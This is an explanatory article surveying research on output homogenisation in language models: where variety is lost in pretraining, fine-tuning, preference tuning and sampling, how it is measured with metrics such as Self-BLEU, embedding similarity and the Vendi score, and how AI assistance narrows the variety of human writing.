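# Keeping generative AI outputs diverse: training data, personalisation and specific user input

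## What output homogenisation is and how a model comes to produce it

Output homogenisation is a fall in the variety of text, images and ideas when people make them with generative AI. The comparison is with either what people would have produced without the AI or the variety in the material it learned from. Most of the research concerns large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and write by predicting text piece by piece. People often ask these models for things that have thousands of possible good answers, such as a slogan, a bedtime story or a research idea, and many of them get much the same answer.

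Homogenisation shows up even in trivial requests. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models from more than twenty developers to "pick a word", and they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The census gave each model 96 such requests, eight times each, and every request named a category with many possible one-word answers ("Name a tree"). In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. Answers from the 87 models from major developers were at least as concentrated as those from the whole field, so small or eccentric models do not explain the result. Models that avoided the favourite answer mostly gave the same runner-up. Someone who asks a chatbot for a word sees only one pleasant, slightly unusual answer, and would have to compare it with many other users' answers to notice the sameness.

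Output homogenisation comes in three forms, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the others. A single model can repeat itself, so that fifty requests for a slogan return fifty near-copies. Models from different companies can produce similar outputs, in which case switching chatbots adds little variety. People who work with AI can also produce similar finished work, even after editing, rejecting and adding to the model's output. Researchers often use the term mode collapse for a model's tendency to return its few most typical answers when many others are acceptable (in statistics, the "mode" is the most frequent value).

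Within-user variation (how much one person's outputs differ from each other) is also distinct from between-user variation (how much outputs differ from one person to the next). A chatbot that gives every user the same list of twenty quite different ideas produces high within-user variation but no between-user variation. That list would suit someone brainstorming alone, but it would be a problem for a teacher marking thirty essays based on it.

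### Where variety is lost

Developers start building a model by assembling a corpus, the text it will learn from. They gather web pages, books and code, then filter out duplicates, spam and whatever their rules count as low quality. If the filters remove a dialect or a style of argument, the model has little chance to learn it later.

In pretraining, the model adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. An ideal predictor would preserve the corpus's variety. If one writer in twenty compares time to a candle, it would give that comparison a 5% probability. Real models learn rare things less reliably because they appear only a few times in the corpus.

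A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on example instructions with example answers. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns how an assistant responds, and a limited set of examples teaches it only a limited range of responses. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, followed two such training pipelines and found that a model's characteristic response conventions emerge during SFT, and that later training strengthens some and weakens others.

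In preference tuning, the next stage, raters compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without the second model. Both methods raise the probability of answers that raters like, and when two answers are equally good, raters lean towards the one that sounds more familiar, a tendency called typicality bias.

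Finally, the model generates a response by sampling words from its probabilities. The usual settings exclude the least likely options to keep the text coherent. The user can then accept the response or ask for something else. Users who don't state their preferences get the default output, and a great many people accept it.

An invented example shows how these losses compound. Suppose a base model, asked for a metaphor about time, would answer with a river 50% of the time, a thief 20%, a weaver 15%, a train 10% and a candle 5%. Suppose tuning then favours the likely answers so strongly that it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The river rises to 77%, while the thief falls to 12%, the weaver to 7%, the train to 3% and the candle to below 1%. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, a common setting, then keeps only the most probable options needed to reach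 at least 90%. The river and thief together reach 89%, so the weaver is also kept, and the train and candle can no longer appear. Four users in five now get a river. (In practice the rule applies token by token, which makes the arithmetic messier but doesn't change its direction.) The candle was in the corpus and the base model, and it kept a small probability after tuning, so an answer can disappear without any single step being drastic.

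Researchers disagree about which training stage contributes most to homogenisation. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that earlier work most consistently attributes it to post-training, meaning SFT and preference tuning together. Qiu and colleagues, however, cite a 2026 finding by Karouzos and colleagues that the stage at which collapse occurs varies with the training data and the pipeline.

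### How alike the models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave the problem its best-known name in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations between users and chatbots, collected 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models, and reported 25 of the models in detail. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with related content get similar lists. Two unrelated texts score near 0 on the resulting similarity scale, and two near-identical texts score close to 1.

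Within a single model, the average similarity of the 50 answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two versions of the Qwen model gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". When Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers to a request and picked out the 50 most alike, those 50 came from about eight different models on average.

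A similarity of 0.8 is far above the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by answers to different requests, but Jiang and colleagues offer that range only as a guide to the scale, and two answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) applies a tougher comparison to the original answers, using pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. A good part of the reported convergence therefore comes from embeddings scoring answers on the same topic as similar. Some convergence remains, since the same-request pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did.

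Repetition is easier to see when ideas are counted directly. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 more recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 604 of the 750 answers included a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so this figure is close to a worst case. We also can't tell from it what people would have said. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, going back at least to Heraclitus, so models that use it often could be accurately reproducing a human habit.

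In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and seven models, each from a different developer. They measured how much the answers varied within each group, with 0 meaning identical answers and higher numbers meaning greater variety.

| Test | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| Creative uses for a common object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
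| A chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as people, averaging 0.711 for originality on the test of creative uses, against 0.696 for people. A shared style did not explain the models' lower variety, since a gap remained (0.708 for models, 0.850 for people) when Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers to the object test, which leave almost no room for style. In another comparison, models from different companies were barely more varied than five models from Meta's Llama family, scoring 0.445 against 0.441, although the test included too few models to have much chance of detecting a modest difference.

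Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models with releases from 2024 to 2026, on 279 open-ended requests with at least 30 usable answers each, and scored the answers on 25 separate properties. For each property they computed

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

where D_intra is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same request, D_inter the distance between answers from different models to the same request, and D_random the distance between answers drawn at random from the whole collection. N is 1 when another model's answer is no further away than a second answer from the same model, and 0 when it is as far away as a random text. For overall content, as embeddings capture it, the three distances were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, which gives an N of about 0.905. For exact overlap in wording N was only 0.341, and for the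 way answers open it was 0.115. The models conveyed much the same content in their own phrasing and layout.

The trend over those years shows the same split. Newer models had become more repetitive on 17 of the 22 properties that changed significantly within models. But models had grown further apart on 14 of the 21 properties that changed significantly between models, although their overall content had become more similar. Switching chatbots can therefore provide a different tone or format, but it helps much less with finding a different idea.

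Companies keep their training data private, so it is hard for outsiders to establish why rival companies' models produce similar content. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share data sources, or that text from one model may have entered another's training data.

### How alike people's work becomes

Similar model outputs would not affect human work if people ignored them, but early experiments, using models now several generations old, gave evidence that people do not. In the best known, as Wenger and Kenett recount it, Doshi and Hauser (2024) compared stories by people writing alone with stories by people who had help from GPT-4. The assisted stories were individually more creative but more similar to one another, so each writer had a reason to use the help even though it made the collection less varied. Padmakumar and He (2024) also found that writing with a model tuned to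 follow instructions reduced the diversity of the texts' content.

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 measured effects from 19 studies comparing people who worked with and without generative AI. They found a small, statistically significant homogenising effect that publication bias does not explain. In the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), the effect is d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would exceed one from the unaided group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

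Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the homogenising effect was strongest when people solved a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A few of the studies tested people again after they had stopped using the AI, and the convergence seemed to persist. This finding rests on little data, as de Rooij and Biskjaer acknowledge. The analysis also relies heavily on text, so it is less informative about music than about writing.

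An effect of a third of a standard deviation is much smaller than the gap of 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations between models and people in Wenger and Kenett's tests, but the two figures measure different things, so their ratio means little. Still, people who use a chatbot bring their own material and discard some of what it offers, which would plausibly reduce the sameness without removing it. If so, the effect should grow as people hand over more of the work.

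The largest study of writing outside the laboratory is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. It covers more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets, and one of its two main parts deserves more trust than the other.

In an observational study, Sourati and colleagues tracked 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts of computer-science papers, month by month from 2018, and measured how much writing complexity varied between texts. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this variance trended downwards in all three collections. It was already falling among the abstracts, but then fell faster. They also used a detector to estimate each month's share of AI-written text. A higher share predicted lower variance later for the stories and abstracts,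 but not for the news, where house style may already have kept the writing uniform. The timing is suggestive but does not rule out other causes, such as changes in who was posting and why.

The study's headline figure comes from its other part, an experiment. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had three models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro) polish them under neutral instructions such as "rephrase". They report that the variance of writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, while the meaning mostly stayed the same, with 87% of rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to their originals. The range comes from 2,000 texts and three models that developers have long since replaced, and it has exceptions. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, though the increase was not statistically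 significant.

The polishing also made it harder to infer writers' traits from their texts. Using other texts whose writers had answered questionnaires about themselves, Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, gender and political affiliation. After a model rewrote the texts, accuracy fell by about 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For age, it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above guessing. The classifiers more often misattributed the rewritten texts to older people, men and Democrats, which suggests that the writing was drifting towards a particular kind of voice rather than a neutral middle.

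### When sameness does no harm

Some of this uniformity is welcome. Everybody who asks for the boiling point of ethanol or the dose of a common drug should get the same answer, and as Wenger and Kenett point out, well-trained models ought to agree on questions of fact. Conventions such as standard spelling, a familiar contract layout and consistent names in a shared codebase also save the reader effort, and varying them for the sake of variety would be a nuisance. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that whether sameness is a problem depends on the task.

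Jiang and colleagues sorted a filtered set of short English queries that users sent to GPT-4, and counted 26,070 that allowed many good answers and 8,817 that did not, a ratio of about three to one. Because of the filtering, this ratio is a poor estimate for chatbot use as a whole, but it does mean that neither kind of query is rare.

The same loss of variety can help one person and hurt another. A classifier can guess a writer's age or politics from their verbal habits, which is as useful to an employer who wants to discriminate as it is to a psychologist who studies language. A job applicant might therefore reasonably want to sound like everyone else. Sourati and colleagues concede that removing those habits may protect people from surveillance, even as it deprives researchers of evidence.

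## Deciding which variety matters and measuring it

Before measuring whether a model's outputs are varied enough, evaluators need to name the task, decide which differences between answers matter for it, collect people's answers to the same request, set a minimum quality, and sample the model many times. People who start with the measurement usually end up counting differences in wording, because those are the easiest to compute. Two reasonable measures can also rank the same models in opposite orders.

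### Naming the task and the differences that count

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Jain and colleagues at MIT and Meta's research laboratory FAIR sort requests into eight categories, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference.

| Task | Example request | Differences that count |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
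| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die | The option chosen |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, but not the result |
| Problem or design with many solutions | Design a room for comfort and low energy use | The solution or strategy |
| Encyclopaedic question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, genre, tone and similar elements |
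| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The viewpoint |

One request can require both consistency and variety. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, gives the example of someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The information on drug interactions and safe doses should be the same in every answer, but the range of treatments should be wide. Dhingra also notes that different users of a chatbot should get different conversations, while each user expects consistency, so whoever sets up the test has to specify whether they are measuring variety across users or within one user's conversations.

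The table's last column describes functional diversity, meaning differences that matter to the user. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. Counting changed names and numbers as variety is a common error, since every measure based on wording registers them. But stripping them out automatically would also be a mistake, because when someone asks for a horse's name or a die roll, the name or number is the whole answer.

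Jain and colleagues tested their categories with 22 annotators, who each labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as "same" or "different". Half the annotators saw only a general definition of a meaningful difference, and half saw the definition for the category. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the category definitions mostly match what people already think. Three language models also judged the pairs using the category definitions, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with those of the group that saw only the general definition. The correlation with that group was lower for embedding distance (0.78) and the share of differing words (0.63).

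Much of the judges' lead comes from the simple categories, where they matched the majority on all 15 pairs. On creative writing, embedding distance scored 0.79, within the judges' range of 0.67 to 0.87. The annotators also agreed with each other least there, at 74%, compared with 99% for questions with one correct answer. No automatic measure can settle whether two poems differ in a way that matters if people often disagree about it.

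### Human answers and a quality floor

A reference set of human answers shows how much variety to expect, and the count of river metaphors lacked one. Zhang and colleagues had eight members of their team answer 100 requests. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. When the request was to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, the people's suggestions included Jumpy, Oolong and Greg, while three of GPT-4o's five printed answers were Silver Mist or Silvermist.

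All eight people worked or studied at the same institution, so Zhang and colleagues treat their answers as a lower bound on human variety. Each person also answered only once, so the answers show how much people differ from one another, but not how much one person's answers vary. Any one of them, asked eight times, would probably name the same car each time. Studying variation within a person requires several answers from each.

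The next step is to set a quality floor, a minimum standard that an output must meet before it counts. Without one, random letters would score as more varied than any novelist's writing. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that noisy or irrelevant text also raises scores for diversity of meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 3.2 model gave 6.74 distinct answers in ten attempts, against 2.88 for GPT-4o. But when they used a combined score, in which repeats earn nothing and new answers earn points for quality, GPT-4o came out ahead, 3.27 to 2.81.

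Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, show that a quality floor can reverse which models rank as more diverse. They gave models 108 programming requests that specified the input but not what the program should do with it, and collected 32 programs per request. A program passed if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two passing programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every test. Base models were more diverse than preference-tuned models on an embedding measure that ignored quality, but less diverse when only passing programs counted. Preference-tuned models repeated themselves more among their passing programs than models with only supervised fine-tuning did, but they still produced more distinct passing programs because many more of their programs passed.

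The formula behind this result, as Shypula and colleagues write it, counts a working program and a broken one as different. A set of sixteen identical working programs and sixteen broken ones would therefore score about 0.52 out of 1, although it contains only one usable idea. Their formula for creative writing avoids this problem by multiplying the quality scores of both texts. The order reversed in creative writing too, although an AI judge assigned the quality scores.

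*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people asked to rate the diversity of a set of answers often factor in its quality. Removing the bad answers first, then asking raters only whether two answers differ, helps to keep judgements of diversity and quality separate.

### What the measures count

Self-BLEU measures repeated wording. It is based on BLEU, which researchers devised to check machine translations and which scores a text by how many short runs of words it shares with reference texts. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains that Self-BLEU scores each output against all the others and takes the average, so a lower figure means more variety. It takes little computation and is good at detecting stock phrases, but it misses ideas repeated in different words. For example, it would rate "time is a river" and "the hours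 flow past like a stream" as different because they share almost no wording.

Mean pairwise embedding similarity, the measure behind *Artificial Hivemind*, addresses this by comparing content. For n outputs with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, it is

S = [2 / n(n − 1)] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

where cos, the cosine similarity, is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. An average over pairs says little about how many ideas there are. Suppose 25 answers give one idea in identical form, 25 give another, and the two ideas have a similarity of 0.2. The mean is about 0.6. Fifty different ideas, each with a similarity of 0.6 to every other, have the same mean.

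Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026)
 split diversity into three components in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*: variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items spread across them) and disparity (how different the kinds are). They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in which one component increased in known steps, then checked whether 21 measures put the sets in the right order. No measure responded to only one component. Graph entropy, which starts by building a network from the embeddings, did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance did worse than several other measures on both simulated data and real text, so they advise against using it. However, its performance also changed with the embedding model, and fifty answers to one request are a very different set from 10,000 encyclopaedia sentences,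 so the ranking of measures may not carry over.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) borrows from ecology the idea of an effective number of species. The calculation starts with a table K of the similarities between all n outputs, with 1 for each output's similarity to itself. Dividing the table by n and taking its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ (numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the set divides into independent patterns) gives

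Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score of a set of n outputs is 1 if they are all identical and n if they have nothing in common. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a set with a score of 4 is as diverse as four completely dissimilar samples.

The Vendi score is easier to interpret than an average similarity, but it depends on the same embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.7 between different ideas. At that level, fifty answers have a Vendi score of only about 5.8, even if no two share an idea. The effective number also depends on how it is defined. For 73 AI-built websites, *One Tool, One Taste* (2026) reports 12.0 effective designs on a variant of the Vendi score, and 8.0 or 6.0 from two ways of counting design categories. Measuring only the top of each page raised the Vendi figure to as much as 16.3. An effective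 number is therefore useful for comparing sets measured in the same way, but not much use by itself.

A variance ratio is simpler. It divides the variance of some property after the use of AI by the variance before, so 1 means no change. Sourati and colleagues reported that the variance of writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, which corresponds to ratios of 0.79 to 0.50. The ratio covers only the property being scored, so essays could stay equally varied in complexity while all coming to make the same argument.

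Counting meaningful categories comes closest to what most users care about. Suppose a model's answers fall into three categories, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A plain count gives 3 and ignores the fact that most people get the same answer. Entropy takes the shares into account:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. Raising e to the power of 0.80 gives about 2.2 effective answers, against 3 if the shares were equal. The figure doesn't reflect how far apart the categories are, and it depends on where the lines between them are drawn. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier to draw those lines automatically, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of its test pairs.

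A plain count of categories tends to rise with the number of samples. With the shares above, five answers will contain 2.1 categories on average, and fifty will almost always contain all three. Comparing five answers from one model with fifty from another would show a difference in variety even if the models were identical. Similarly, the ratio of different words to total words tends to fall as a text gets longer, because the writer has already used the common words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) warns that the scores it compares, including Self-BLEU, aren't meaningfully comparable when lengths differ. It treats cutting every text to the length of the shortest as a crude remedy and advises reporting length next to every score.

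### Separating variation within users from variation between them

All these measures can give a misleading result if someone pools the outputs of many users. For any property with a numerical score, the total variance splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within users + variance between users' means

In an invented example, three people each write two stories, and someone scores each story's formality from 0 to 100. They then do the same with a chatbot, at a low and a high randomness setting.

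| Condition | Ana | Ben | Caro | Within users | Between users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 44, 46 | 50, 52 | 56, 58 | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| AI, low randomness | 49, 51 | 50, 52 | 51, 53 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| AI, high randomness | 44, 56 | 45, 57 | 46, 58 | 36 | 0.67 | 36.67 |

Without AI, each person is consistent and the three differ clearly. At low randomness, the chatbot leaves each person just as consistent but moves their averages from 45, 51 and 57 to 50, 51 and 52. Raising the randomness increases the variance within users from 1 to 36 but leaves the variance between them at 0.67. The total variance is now higher than without AI, so anyone looking only at the total would conclude that variety had returned, even though Ana's stories are still as hard to tell from Caro's as they were at low randomness.

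Extra randomness spreads each user's outputs around an average but gives the model no information about how users differ. If everyone sends the same request to a model that has no other information about them, their outputs will have the same long-run average at any given randomness setting.

In real samples, users' averages also vary by chance. If the variance within users is 36 and each user supplies four outputs, chance adds about 36/4 = 9 to the observed variance between their averages. An analyst who doesn't subtract this will overestimate how much users differ, and the error will shrink only as each user supplies more outputs.

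### Does variety cost quality?

Many researchers describe a trade-off in which more varied answers are worse answers. Jain and colleagues argue that part of it comes from measuring both things badly, and they tested this with 344 requests and five models, collecting five answers to each request. In one condition they simply sampled repeatedly. In another they kept asking for "a different response". In a third, the model first classified the task and then received a request for the relevant kind of difference, such as a new genre or point of view for a story. AI judges counted how many of the five answers were functionally distinct. Claude 4 Sonnet's averages for six of the categories were:

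| Task | Repeated sampling | "A different response" | Task-specific request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Many correct answers | 1.19 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Problem with one solution | 1.04 | 1.38 | 2.49 |
| Encyclopaedic question | 1.13 | 1.57 | 3.13 |
| Creative writing | 1.47 | 2.98 | 4.62 |
| Advice or opinion | 1.25 | 2.98 | 4.11 |

A general request for something different was enough when the alternatives were obvious, as with naming a country. For stories and advice, a task-specific request that said what should differ added considerably more variety. On questions with one correct answer, the general request made responses worse, since any second answer must be wrong. The task-specific request reduced this problem, but it made the models more consistent, not necessarily more accurate.

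The judges used much the same definitions of difference as the task-specific requests did, which gives those requests an advantage in the count. The method also relies on the model classifying the task correctly. The three commercial models did so for 82% to 86% of the requests, but the two small open models did so for only 56% and 46%.

To test the trade-off between variety and quality, Jain and colleagues first measured variety by differences in vocabulary, and quality with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. By these measures, more variety came with much lower quality. They then measured variety by counting functionally distinct answers, and quality by having AI judges grade each answer from 1 to 5 against a checklist written for that request. They describe the remaining trade-off as negligible for GPT-4o.

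The scores for individual categories support this better for creative writing than for some other tasks. Claude's checklist score for creative writing fell only from 4.73 to 4.53 while its number of distinct answers tripled. In another version of the experiment, GPT-4o wrote all five task-specific answers in a single reply, and its scores fell by about a full point on a five-point scale, from 4.66 to 3.66 on open-ended problems and from 4.41 to 3.39 on encyclopaedic questions. Part of the drop may come from fitting five answers into a reply of at most 1,024 tokens, since GPT-4o's scores fell less when it wrote them one at a time. A question like why Newton is famous may also have one best answer, so a fifth perspective on it would be weaker.

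Any such result depends on the judge of quality, and AI judges tend to favour conventional answers. In the supplementary appendix to *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues report ratings from the reward model that Zhang and colleagues used for their combined score. When the request was for a world history book topic, the model gave "The Enlightenment in Europe" 10 out of 10 and "Tibetan sky burial in Tibet" 2 out of 10. Among wedding dress ideas, a French lace gown scored 6 and a gender-neutral jumpsuit with a train scored 1. On this scale, a system that produced only conventional answers would do very well, and any attempt to add variety would appear to lower quality.

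GPT-4o, which Luo and colleagues used to judge relevance, had a milder form of the same bias. It marked 108 of 500 answers as only partially relevant, but 77% of those were fully relevant according to most human raters. Luo and colleagues then accepted both grades, which raised the judge's agreement with people from 80% to 97%. Some of that rise occurred because two grades are easier to agree on than three. Still, a judge that only has to decide whether an answer fits the request has fewer chances to mark down an unfamiliar one. Having people read a sample of the rejected answers would show whether the relevance threshold is removing bad answers or merely unusual ones.

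## Broadening the training corpus: what wider coverage can and cannot do

A model can fail to give an unusual answer because its training corpus never contained it, or because the model rarely produces it even though the corpus did. Adding data can fix the first problem but may not help with the second. Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell which problem is the cause, since the answer is missing in both cases.

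Researchers separate the two by comparing a model's outputs with its training data. Most training corpora are private, so researchers must either use open models or make an informed guess about what a closed model was trained on.

### How much of the corpus reaches the output

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, used OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three families of models with public training data. They took openings of three to five tokens from the training text and compared the few tokens that really came next with those the models generated. A corpus seldom has many continuations of exactly the same opening, so they measured variety over all the openings together:

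conditional diversity = Vendi score of (opening + continuation) pairs / Vendi score of openings alone

The ratio estimates the effective number of different continuations, excluding differences between the openings. For OLMo, it was 339 in the training text and 297 in text sampled from the model's full probabilities, a fall of 12%. For Pythia and GPT-Neo, the fall was 8%. Top-p sampling at 0.9 increased the fall to 12–15%, and always taking the most probable token increased it to 31–35%.

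Pythia and GPT-Neo are base models, so some variety disappears before any training to follow instructions. The loss is fairly small under plain sampling, and it shrinks as the model is given more context. After an opening of 32 tokens, OLMo's 16-token continuations were only 1.5% less diverse than the real ones. But continuations this short are weak evidence of whether a model can still produce a rare plot or argument.

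Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared whole answers. They use "generative monoculture" to mean that a model's outputs are narrower than the training data available for the task. For each of 742 books, they collected ten reviews from the website Goodreads and had several models write up to ten more. A classifier then marked every review as positive or negative. The share of books whose reviews were all positive was:

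| Who wrote the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (tuned with RLHF) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The base model had learned readers' conflicting opinions of books, but its tuned versions hardly ever reproduced that disagreement. Adding more critical reviews to the pretraining data would probably have changed little.

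For the second task, Wu and colleagues compared correct human solutions to 100 easy problems from the programming site Codeforces with correct solutions by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. A plagiarism detector gave the human solutions to every problem a score of zero and the models' solutions very high scores. The models also used a narrower range of algorithms. However, their programs were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human submission. They also ran faster and used less memory, so some of the missing variety was slow code not worth restoring.

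These models are several generations old, and Wu and colleagues had to guess that Goodreads and the programming solutions were in the training data. The Llama 2 rows differ in training data as well as method, because separate teams built Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat.

### Where the narrowing begins

The book reviews suggest that post-training causes most of the loss of diversity, and several studies from 2026 support this. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin asked base and post-trained models from eight families for the best solution to climate change. They used 64 wordings of the question, collected 50 answers to each, and sorted the key terms into 48 topics. After post-training, the models mentioned renewable energy far more often, and social and political change or alternative economic systems far less. In a similar test on poverty and homelessness, universal basic income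 became more common and reform of landlordship less common.

Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as about 45 times more likely to appear in the answers of large post-trained models than in those of the smaller base models. That figure is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of frequencies exaggerates the change. If a base model mentioned renewables in 10% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise the share to about 83%, roughly an eightfold increase.

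Using the base model as the baseline isolates the effect of post-training, but it can't detect anything that pretraining had already dropped. One result hints that training data matters too. ClimateGPT, a model fine-tuned to answer climate questions, used more varied key terms than the general post-trained models, though it still showed some of the same shifts. It also differs from those models in other ways, so its training text may not be the reason.

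Other comparisons find that variety is present before post-training. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models continued Reddit conversations in much more varied ways than instruction-tuned models. According to *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger models are less diverse than smaller ones after post-training, but not before it. Diversity also fell with more post-training examples.

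Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss stage by stage. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developer publishes a copy of the model after each stage along three routes. "Think" learns from about 2.3 million worked solutions that two other models wrote. "Instruct" learns from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. "RL-Zero" goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the changes in embedding diversity, as a percentage of the base model's, were:

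| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

With broader examples, the model lost less variety during SFT but more during DPO, and ended with about the same amount. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when and how suddenly variety disappears, but not how much remains at the end. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already lost variety, and its examples also differed in format.

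RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but gained much less from training. It solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems in one set, against 93% for Think. An AI judge rated its stories no better than the base model's, but preferred those of Think and Instruct more than 97% of the time. Some of the base model's variety consisted of errors. On one programming test, less than a tenth of the lost diversity came from a narrower range of correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions.

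### Whether post-training creates the favourites or reveals them

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models acquire a tendency toward certain answers in pretraining, and that post-training reveals and strengthens it. They started with the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and measured the mean similarity of a model's 50 answers after each training stage. They tested OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 (a family of post-trained versions of Llama 3.1).

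| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues take this to mean that convergence is already established after SFT. The OLMo figures fit that reading better than the Tulu ones. After SFT, Tulu 3 8B's answers were only about as similar as the different-idea pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues measured, and DPO then raised their similarity by nearly 0.1. The comparison also leaves out the base models, which need special prompts to answer, so it can't show how much SFT contributed.

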